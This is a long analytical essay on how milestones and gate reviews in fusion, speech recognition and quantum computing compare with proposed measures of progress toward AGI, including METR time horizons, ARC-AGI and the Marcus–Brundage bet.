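The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fires 192 laser beams at a tiny metal cylinder that holds a capsule of hydrogen fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, a target gain (energy released divided by energy delivered) of about 1.5. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it delivered to the target. A National Academy of Sciences review had defined ignition as a gain above 1 in 1997, and the laboratory had missed a 2012 deadline for reaching it, so the laboratory could not have chosen the definition to suit the result.

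But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid to produce those 2.05. For a power plant, the relevant ratio is electricity out to electricity in:

$$G_{\text{plant}} = \eta_{\text{laser}} \times G_{\text{target}} \times \eta_{\text{heat}}$$

The first factor is the share of grid electricity that becomes laser light, here about 0.7%. The last is the share of fusion heat that a plant could turn back into electricity, which can reasonably be assumed to be 40%. Multiplying 0.007 by the target gain of 1.5 and by 0.4 gives about 0.004, so the plant would get back around four joules for every thousand it used. To break even, it would need a target gain of about 370 with these lasers, or about 17 with lasers that were 15% efficient. The facility's lasers were not designed for efficiency, since its main purpose is nuclear weapons research. By April 2025 it had raised the target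 gain to about 4.

The laboratory had earlier reached a different kind of break-even. *Fuel gain exceeding unity in an inertially confined fusion implosion* (Hurricane et al., 2014) reported more fusion energy than had reached the fuel. The best shot released about 17 kilojoules, less than 1% of the laser energy. The laboratory therefore reached break-even relative to the energy delivered to the fuel by 2014 and relative to the laser energy delivered to the target in 2022, but no fusion plant has yet reached break-even.

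Enthusiasts and sceptics can accept all of these numbers, because energy is the same quantity at every boundary and anyone who knows the efficiencies can convert one ratio into another.

### Speech understanding and the conditions of a target

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories compared the appeal of speech recognition research to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history by kube-dojo, presents the targets that followed as an answer to this kind of criticism. ARPA (now DARPA), the US defence research agency, commissioned a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University. The original idea was a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would work over the telephone by 1973. In 1971 the group concluded that three years was too short and proposed an easier target for 1976, with a "moderate chance of success".

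Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon system, was ready that summer. The 1971 targets and its reported results compare as follows:

| Condition | Target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Five |
| Sound | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
| Grammar | Highly artificial | Restricted, for document retrieval |
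| Semantic error | Below 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second | 80 times real time, on one running 0.35 million |

Semantic error counts a sentence as wrong only if the system's interpretation would lead to the wrong action. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, gives Harpy 91% accuracy on whole sentences, an error of 9%, which is just within a 10% limit. If this figure and the semantic error figure come from the same test, nearly half of the sentences Harpy misrecognized still led to the right action.

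Harpy met its speed target, which was a few times real time on an assumed computer. That allowed 200–500 million instructions for each second of speech. A user would have waited 80 seconds for each second of speech, but the computer Harpy ran on executed only 0.35 million instructions per second. Harpy therefore used 28 million instructions per second of speech, roughly a tenth of the number allowed.

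In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy reported that Harpy satisfied the original goals and exceeded some of them, and called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Reddy had helped to develop Harpy and had sat on the group that wrote the targets. His dual role matters little for the error rate, which had a numerical target, but more for the conditions that the group had left vague. Later accounts disagree about whether tuning the system with 20 to 30 sentences per speaker was "slight" or "substantial". On a separate test with strings of spoken digits, Reddy gives an error rate of 2%, which rose to 7% with voice templates not tuned to the speaker, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

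The biggest gap in the 1971 target was the grammar. The target fixed the number of words but asked only for a "highly artificial" syntax, so a contractor could meet it with an easy task or a hard one. A restrictive grammar makes recognition easier because fewer words could come next. The accounts from 1977 and 1979 give different averages for how many words Harpy had to choose between. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, had a semantic error of 16% on Harpy's grammar and 26% on a more complex one with the same vocabulary. A group at IBM argued in 1983 that vocabulary size alone was "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty, and proposed perplexity, which reflects how many plausible next words remain.

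According to kube-dojo, Harpy was the only one of four competing systems to meet the targets, yet the programme looked much less successful when judged by whether ARPA kept funding the same line of work. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* lists DARPA's "frustration" with the Carnegie Mellon work among the episodes that reduced AI funding. Part of the disagreement is about whether the sponsor was paying for a prototype with stated properties, which it got, or for a machine that understood ordinary speech, which it did not get.

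Harpy was also a poor guide to the methods that later succeeded. It searched a precompiled network of permitted sentences, which Reddy conceded would be hard, though not impossible, to extend beyond 10,000 words. Harpy's developers had borrowed the network from an earlier system, Dragon, but removed its transition probabilities. IBM's researchers, working without ARPA money, built their approach around probabilities learned from data, and later speech recognisers followed it.

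### Quantum computing and the review of a plan

DARPA now runs a much more elaborate set of gates for quantum computers, machines that would use quantum physics to solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative began in 2024 and asks whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" machine, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost, by 2033. Altepeter (2024), in *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, set out the stages for prospective applicants:

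| Stage | Question | Planned length | Maximum funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the concept plausible? | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | Is the research plan sound, and which prototypes would test its main risks? | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Can the company build the machine as designed, and will it work as intended? | About 36 months | $300 million |

In Stage A of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, a government team grades each concept on 50 items, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". The items cover the physical parts of the machine, how it would work, and the company's processes, including its supply chain. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024) explains that the team judges companies against published criteria and "not each other", and that any number may pass, including none. The team therefore doesn't have to compare qubits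 (the basic units of a quantum computer) made from trapped atoms with qubits made from silicon, a comparison that DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) describes as a significant challenge. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) says that the testers will examine the path to a useful machine and will not track incremental improvements to existing ones. DARPA also bars contractors from advising it while they take part as developers.

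DARPA had assessed more than 20 companies by October 2026, when it moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C alongside Microsoft and PsiQuantum. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) quotes IonQ's chief executive calling the move "a significant vote of confidence" and IBM's director of research saying that it "validates the strength" of the company's path. Both comments came before most of the hardware testing, which takes place in Stage C. In *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026), the programme's managing director says that Stage C is where "we begin moving from plans to proof". A company that completes Stage C will have persuaded DARPA that it is ready to finalise the design and start manufacturing, but it will not have built a useful quantum computer. IonQ's agreement is worth up to $300 million through 2029,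 but most of that depends on later funding decisions.

PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* criticised the order in which companies advanced. When Microsoft and PsiQuantum were the only companies in Stage C, neither had publicly demonstrated a logical qubit, one protected against errors, on the hardware under review. Quantinuum, with some of the strongest public results, was still in Stage B. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were ahead partly because they had come through an earlier pilot programme. A company with weak public results may also have a strong plan, but outsiders can't check this because the testers need permission from both the company and DARPA to reveal the company's proprietary information.

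The definition of success is also open to some argument. DARPA (2026) expects to measure computational value in dollars and asks applicants to propose how to calculate it. For most suggested uses, nobody has yet made a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computer. A fixed deadline can also tempt applicants to overpromise. One prospective applicant asked whether a company that expected to succeed in 2036 should exaggerate and promise 2033. DARPA advised applicants to describe what they would build by 2036 and what they would have accomplished by 2033.

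In September 2024 DARPA considered success by 2033 unlikely. By October 2026 DARPA thought it more likely than not that at least one company would manage it, on the grounds that different technologies face different obstacles. This reasoning can turn several long shots into a good bet. Suppose that each of the six companies in Stage C had a 12% chance and that their chances were independent. The chance that at least one succeeded would be

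$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^6 \approx 0.54$$

If all six depended on solving the same problem, the chance could be as low as 12%.

### Readiness levels adapted to AI

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adapts NASA's scale to software that learns from data. The levels run from 0, for basic research, to 9, for deployment, with a review at each step. Level 4 requires a demonstration on real data, and at level 5 researchers hand the work over to product engineers. A short document, or "card", accompanies the project and records its data, tests, known weaknesses and intended use.

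Unlike a spacecraft part, a learning system can get worse without anyone changing it, when the world stops resembling its training data. Lavin and colleagues therefore require monitoring at level 9 and allow a project to move back down the scale, for example to level 4 when a deployed system needs new data or a new method. The scale helps an organisation decide whether a system is safe to release for a given job, but a high level is little evidence of progress toward AGI, since a spam filter can also reach level 9.

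*Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) assigns a readiness level only together with a stated degree of generality, and plots the two against each other for each technology. The speech-understanding system Harpy, for example, would have had a respectable level for retrieving documents with a 1,011-word vocabulary, a lower one for 10,000 words over the telephone, and perhaps level 1 or 2 for open conversation. A statement that "speech understanding is at level 5" would have hidden these differences.

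When the researchers assessed the technologies of the time, narrow ones reached high readiness levels and more general ones did not. General-purpose assistants have since become ordinary products, so the charts would look very different today. The method still guards against the common mistake of combining the readiness of a system that does a narrow version of a task with the generality of one that attempts a broad version and barely works. Its weakness is that researchers have to choose the steps of generality for each technology by judgement. Two steps for translation and two for robotics need not be equally large, and there is no obvious way to add them up into progress toward AGI.

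### The gate as a formula

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a gate that covers many abilities at once. The tests fall into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and each family f has several batteries, or sets of tasks. An agent π gets its worst battery score as its score for the family:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{\mathcal{B} \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, \mathcal{B})$$

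Here "inf" means, in effect, the lowest value. The agent reaches level ℓ only if, for every family,

$$F_f(\pi) \ge \theta_{f,\ell}$$

where θ is the threshold for that family at that level. The agent must also stay above the thresholds when testers make controlled changes to the tasks and the environment.

An invented agent with three families shows how strict this is:

| Family | First battery | Second battery | Family score | Threshold | Result |
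|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 78 | 78 | 70 | Pass |
| Tool use | 90 | 88 | 88 | 80 | Pass |
| Memory | 95 | 40 | 40 | 60 | Fail |

The agent averages 79 across the six batteries but does not reach the level. Even a perfect reasoning score would not change that, because a gate of this kind never lets one ability make up for another, as averaging does to some degree. The gate also differs from taking the lowest score because each family has its own threshold, so a score of 65 would pass in memory but fail in tool use. Google DeepMind's suggestion that a system should beat the median person on all ten faculties amounts to a gate with ten families and one shared threshold.

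Requiring an agent to pass every family can fail a capable agent when scores are noisy. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each of ten families on a given day, and the chances were independent, it would pass all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Adding families or batteries can only make the gate harder to pass, so a failure may reflect the number of tests more than the agent's ability. Repeated runs would reduce this problem but not remove it.

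Chojecki describes five levels, from narrow systems that need human oversight at every step to "AGI", which requires sustained improvement without human help across diverse batteries of tests. Chojecki gives no numerical thresholds and tests no system. The top level is unusual because a machine that matched people at everything but did not improve itself would not reach it. Improvement on any fixed test with a maximum score has to stop eventually, so the testers would need to keep making the tests harder.

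### What carries over to general intelligence

The most useful lesson from the speech programme is to specify the test conditions as well as the score. The 1971 group specified the room, the microphone and the speed of the computer, and people still argued about the tuning and the grammar. An AI company that announces a milestone in computer use would need to fix its tasks and test conditions, including the amount of human help, before running the test. Otherwise it can choose them afterwards in its own favour, perhaps unintentionally.

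The reported cost of an AI result, like the reported energy gain of a fusion experiment, depends on which inputs are counted. An AI system might solve a problem cheaply on its successful attempt, but only after a thousand failed attempts and a week of an expert's time spent choosing the right one. Counting only the successful attempt is like counting only the laser light that reached the target as the energy input to a fusion experiment. This measurement is legitimate and may be the right one for a scientific question, but a company planning to use the system needs to know the whole cost.

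In fusion, people who draw the boundary in different places can still convert one another's figures. There is no such conversion between definitions of general intelligence such as "does most economically valuable work" and "learns new skills as efficiently as a person". DARPA's test for quantum computers, which is whether their value exceeds their cost, would be fairly easy to apply to AI, but a pocket calculator would pass it because it measures usefulness rather than generality.

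Engineers also know a good deal about machines they have not yet built. Physicists can calculate how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, before it ignites, and DARPA's testers can list 50 things that a plan for a quantum computer should cover. Nobody has a comparable list for AGI. Developers can make some predictions of the kind NASA requires. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used results from much smaller models to forecast how well the finished model would predict text, but it also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. Without a list of parts or a theory of how abilities develop, nobody can tell how many gates are left after an AI system passes one.

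DARPA is optimistic about quantum computing because the machines are varied, but this reason applies only weakly to AI. The leading AI companies mostly train similar networks on similar data, so an obstacle that stopped one might well stop the others, and a solution found by one might spread quickly.

Finally, a gate review matters because someone can withhold money if a programme fails it. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft gave both companies a reason to care how to recognise AGI. Now that no contract depends on the term, neither company needs the other's approval to use it.

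## Whether passing an AI milestone shows partial progress

Passing a milestone does not necessarily show partial progress toward AGI, though companies often announce milestones as if it did. A system might pass one without being any closer to AGI, or a system that is much closer might fail it.

### The cognitive synergy argument

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, note that AGI researchers broadly agreed on some tests for human-level AGI, such as a robot that passes university under the same rules as other students, but could not agree on a test for partial progress. Proposed tests included making coffee in an unfamiliar house and learning an arbitrary video game. For each one, some researchers believed that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected a clever team to pass it with a program built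 for that test alone.

Goertzel and Wigmore suppose that human-level intelligence, on a computer of limited power, comes from many components that work closely together, such as several kinds of memory that each learn in their own way. They call this cognitive synergy. They also suppose that an incomplete set of components performs badly. In their illustration, a machine with all ten of the components it needs reaches the human level, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven may hardly be able to do anything. They chose the number ten only for convenience and expect that many different sets of components could work.

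The last premise is that for any task, some much simpler program does better than a system with six of the ten components. Goertzel and Wigmore find this plausible because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build, and probably more complicated, than one that works alone. This matched their experience with OpenCog, their own AGI project.

If all three premises hold, a team that has built six of the ten components will lose every intermediate test to teams that have not started on AGI. The test scores would then not indicate which team is closer to AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore advise AGI developers not to worry much about a lack of impressive early results, since "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use".

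The argument depends mostly on the last premise. With only the first two, an eight-component system would still beat a six-component one, so a test could at least rank them correctly. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, and Goertzel used it as an example. A machine that understood text as people do should compress it extremely well. But contestants can make small gains by adjusting existing compression methods, which Goertzel did not consider a step toward AGI, and there may be no feasible results between those small gains and extremely good compression.

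Goertzel and Wigmore say that they have proved nothing. Another reader, Tom Michael, who assessed people with brain injuries, gave some support for the first premise. Planning depends on several mental processes at once, so a test can show that a patient plans badly without showing which process the injury damaged. This is good evidence that human abilities depend on one another, but weaker evidence about machines, because an injury removes part of a brain that was designed to use it, while engineers can design a machine to work without that part from the start.

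### How the argument has fared

People could use this argument to defend failing projects as well as promising ones. If both kinds produce poor demonstrations for years, a poor demonstration doesn't help a funder tell them apart. Goertzel and Wigmore deny that they want to avoid testing, and say they would celebrate a convincing measure of partial progress. Goertzel also accepted that a team can measure progress within its own approach, for example by how many components work. But that measure will only persuade people who already trust the approach. A funder who doesn't could still review the plan in detail, as DARPA does with quantum computers, though that is harder for AGI.

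Goertzel made a checkable prediction about a test that would be hard for special-purpose programs to win, one made up of many different tasks that no team had seen beforehand. He predicted that AGI programs would do very badly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in one large jump, and then improve steadily. He called the jump the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

General-purpose language models are an exception to this pattern, because they have improved on many tasks at once over several years. On the ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. It was much better at mathematics and reasoning, although both models lacked the important ability to store long-term memories. General models are also used for jobs such as translation and summarising, for which developers used to build separate programs. A special-purpose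 chess engine still beats them at chess, so the last premise holds for some tasks but clearly not for all.

A defender of the argument could reply that language models passed the critical level before anyone was looking for it, that they are only large collections of narrow skills, or that the jump is still to come. Any of these could be true. But the last two would fit almost any system with almost any score, so anyone who relies on them should say what result would count against them.

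### The first-step objection

Goertzel and Wigmore were concerned that tests can miss real progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, was concerned that tests can show steady improvement that doesn't lead to general intelligence. He credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that success on a limited version of a problem is the first step on a path to solving the whole problem. Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. His brother Stuart compared claims based on this assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

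A monkey climbing a tree gets measurably closer to the moon with every branch, but climbing trees will never get it there. Dreyfus thought early AI was in this position. Its programs did well in small artificial worlds, which their developers expected to enlarge gradually. But everyday life depends on a vast background of common sense that the programs lacked and their methods could not supply.

John Laird and Robert Wray described a similar engineering problem in 2010. A design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the others without failing the ones it already meets. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes their description.

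One reply to Dreyfus is that his objection applies to every unfinished project, including those that later succeed. It shows only that early success does not guarantee the final result, not that no progress has occurred. The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is convincing because everyone knows how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody knows the corresponding distances for AI.

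Another reply is that a method's record matters. The early programs that Dreyfus criticised mostly succeeded once, in the setting their developers wrote them for. Language models have kept improving across many generations and subjects using variations of one method. This record makes the method less likely to fail at the next step, but it doesn't show how far the progress will continue.

The objection that a method may have a ceiling is most useful for choosing which milestones to examine. If a method has a ceiling, some abilities should stay low however much the others improve, as long-term memory did in 2025. A milestone in one of these abilities is therefore better evidence about whether the method can lead to general intelligence than another record in mathematics.

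### A landscape instead of a ladder

Goertzel was also one of the twelve people who wrote the 2012 roadmap, along with Adams, Arel and Joscha Bach. The roadmap grew out of an October 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. A technology roadmap usually shows a single series of steps, but the group could not agree on an order. Researchers who built robots wanted to begin with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, so the group drew a landscape that people could cross by different routes.

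One axis of this landscape follows the stages of a child's individual development, as described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from their culture. On it the group placed six scenarios, each of which combines an environment with a set of tasks:

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones unknown to its developers, from picture, sound and score |
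| Preschool | Play, talk and learn like a young child, as a robot or a virtual character |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or put a film into words |
| School | Join a real high school class through an avatar and learn at the pace of the students |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste |

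Full human-level AGI is at the far corner. The group took its standard for this from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, under which machines must be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay.

The roadmap also lists 14 areas of competence, such as memory, reasoning and social interaction, and offers a rule of thumb. A system that does well in 25% of the areas (four), across several scenarios, has made "interesting AGI progress". At 50% (seven), its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% (thirteen), they could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues admit that the rule is not rigorous. It also fits poorly with the cognitive synergy argument that Goertzel had published a year earlier. If a machine with six or seven of its ten components can hardly do anything, most of the competences would appear together near the end, and hardly any machine would ever score 25%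 or 50%.

The group did worry about what programmers call a big switch statement, a program that recognises which task it has and hands it to one of many special-purpose programs. Their precautions were to define tasks broadly, to test in an arbitrary preschool or textbook instead of one chosen in advance, and to include tasks that require learning.

Not fixing an order for the milestones looks wise in hindsight, because language models passed written exams for lawyers and doctors years before any robot could reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Using child development as the map's main direction looks less wise, because a machine that can pass a law exam without first having a preschooler's abilities has no obvious place on the map.

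### METR's time horizon

The roadmap has no common scale for comparing its scenarios. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed using the time a task takes a person as such a scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents seemed to fail more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for single steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

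METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so one success in one hour and another in four hours make it a two-hour task. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

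$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side by β. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t for which log₂ t = α/β.

Suppose the fit gives α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. Then α/β is 8, so the 50% horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, or just over four hours. For an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the horizon drops to 52 minutes. For a 99% chance, it is little more than one minute. This invented model has a "four-hour horizon", but a user who needs near-certainty could trust it only with very short tasks. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

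A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

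Horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats it from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The numbers are fairly consistent, since Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and at that rate 12 hours would have grown to about 46.

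METR needed the update because models could solve nearly all of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set, released in January, as nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, its upper limit is hard to estimate, and METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. New tasks slightly change what the horizon measures, as METR (2026) acknowledged of the January set, so the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others.

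Time horizons have at least made forecasts easy to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A horizon of one work week, if that means 40 hours, is about the length she had given a 20% chance of being exceeded.

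### Criticisms of the time horizon

Some critics doubt that equal steps on METR's chart mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks which take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that still longer tasks will get harder at the same rate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference everywhere on the scale. Without such a unit, a claim that ability is "growing exponentially" may reflect the choice of scale more than how the machines are changing. Hours of work still matter to employers in their own right, even if they are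 a poor measure of intelligence.

The human times are another weak point, because METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for such uncertainty, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The small number of tasks is also a concern. *How to game the METR plot* objects that just 14 tasks "ruled AI discourse in 2025" and suggests that horizons may add little to plain accuracy.

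The most serious criticism for claims about AGI is that METR's original tasks are limited to self-contained work that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking also makes it easy to train models by trial and error. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. On video-understanding tasks, it found that the time a task takes people barely predicted whether a model would succeed, so a horizon there would mean little.

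The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time horizon has grown about 600-fold since GPT-4, from 4 minutes to roughly 40 hours. This counts against Dreyfus's objection, at least in software, where early success did turn out to be a step toward much more. Judgment is now a better place to look for a limit, though two tasks are too few to show that one exists.

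### ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2

When models catch up, METR lengthens its tasks, while the ARC Prize Foundation replaces the whole test. François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People need little knowledge to do this, and the foundation keeps the puzzles for official scoring private, so memorising published ones should not help.

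Early language models did very poorly on version 1 of ARC-AGI, however much they knew. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the ARC Prize Foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. ARC Prize (2025) credits the test with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning systems. This seems fair, since o3's jump came from a new kind of training and not only from a larger model. The test had by then served as a milestone, but nobody at the foundation considered o3 to be AGI.

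Version 2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The first reasoning models scored in the single digits. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and in February 2026, less than a year after the release, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The results also directly test Goertzel and Wigmore's last premise, that a simple program will beat a partly general one. On version 1, the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45%. Another network, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it saw each puzzle, scored 20%. Neither can do anything except solve puzzles of this kind, so a moderate score on version 1 is poor evidence of generality. On version 2, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%, and the winner of the 2025 competition, a purpose-built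 system, scored 24%, well behind Opus 4.5. The comparison is not quite fair, because the competition held entrants to about $0.20 per puzzle while Opus 4.5 used $2.20. The best result that December combined the two approaches. The company Poetiq wrote special-purpose software around a general model, Gemini 3 Pro, and raised its score from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost per puzzle.

ARC Prize suspects that part of the rise came from familiarity with the format. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC uses for its numbers, although the testers had given it only the numbers. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC in training. It had not seen the private puzzles, but a model can prepare for them without memorising any if they resemble the public ones closely enough. ARC Prize could not tell how much this familiarity had helped.

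To fix this, the foundation introduced a third version, ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format of interactive games. It had announced its policy of replacing versions in advance, though people sometimes call such replacements moving the goalposts. Chollet holds that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard gives a definite end point without needing a list of components, but it doesn't measure the distance left, because no one knows how many more versions the test-makers will be able to think of. They might also run out of ideas while AI still has weaknesses.

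### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage fixed their end point at the start. At the end of 2024 they made a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage, who expected that it would, put up $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. The tasks, somewhat shortened, are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
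2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without citing cases that don't exist.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert.
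7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AGI Society reports that Marcus pointed to these criteria again in September 2026, in response to Jensen Huang's statement that AGI had arrived. The bet has another year to run, and the evidence so far is uneven. It is strongest for the last task, since OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. That is only one proof, and not an arbitrary one, but it was unusually demanding. The proof is also the kind of result that the ninth task describes, though how much people helped to find it would matter for the bet. On games, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on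 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but those are small puzzle worlds, and the task covers almost any video game.

Several of the other milestones depend on reliability. A model that writes nine accurate obituaries and invents a fact in the tenth has arguably failed, and a 50% time horizon is weak evidence about whether a long program is free of bugs. For books and screenplays, the result will depend largely on the judges' taste.

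The threshold of eight tasks out of ten is strict because three of them call for work good enough for a major prize. A system that could do only the other seven would fail, and almost no person could do eight. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of breadth, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but a system could fail and still match most people at most things. It also matters whether a single system has to do all eight, since different OpenAI models found and checked the Navier–Stokes proof.

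### What makes a milestone informative

Passing a milestone is good evidence of generality only if narrow systems usually fail it. Suppose that 100 systems attempt one, of which 20 are broadly capable and 80 are narrow. If 18 of the broad systems and 48 of the narrow ones pass, only 27% of those that pass are broad, slightly more than the 20% that were broad to begin with. If only 8 of the narrow ones pass, 69% of those that pass are broad. Making the tasks harder does not necessarily help, since the broad systems may fail too. Goertzel's suggestion of a varied set of unannounced tasks is better, provided that one system does all of them and its developers don't change it between tasks. Such a test takes a lot of work to maintain, because testers can use each task only once or twice before developers start to prepare for it.

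A team that accepts the cognitive synergy argument can't promise steady gains, but it can say how many components it expects to need before capability jumps, and roughly when it will have them. If that date passes and the components work separately but not together, there is reason to doubt the design.

A milestone is also more useful when somebody has decided beforehand what to do once a system passes it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest milestones of this kind for governments. For example, they suggest that planners who assume AGI is far away should revise that assumption once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from one week to four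 in about seven months, though only at a 50% success rate. Because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, the RAND researchers would combine several imperfect signals rather than wait for a definitive one.

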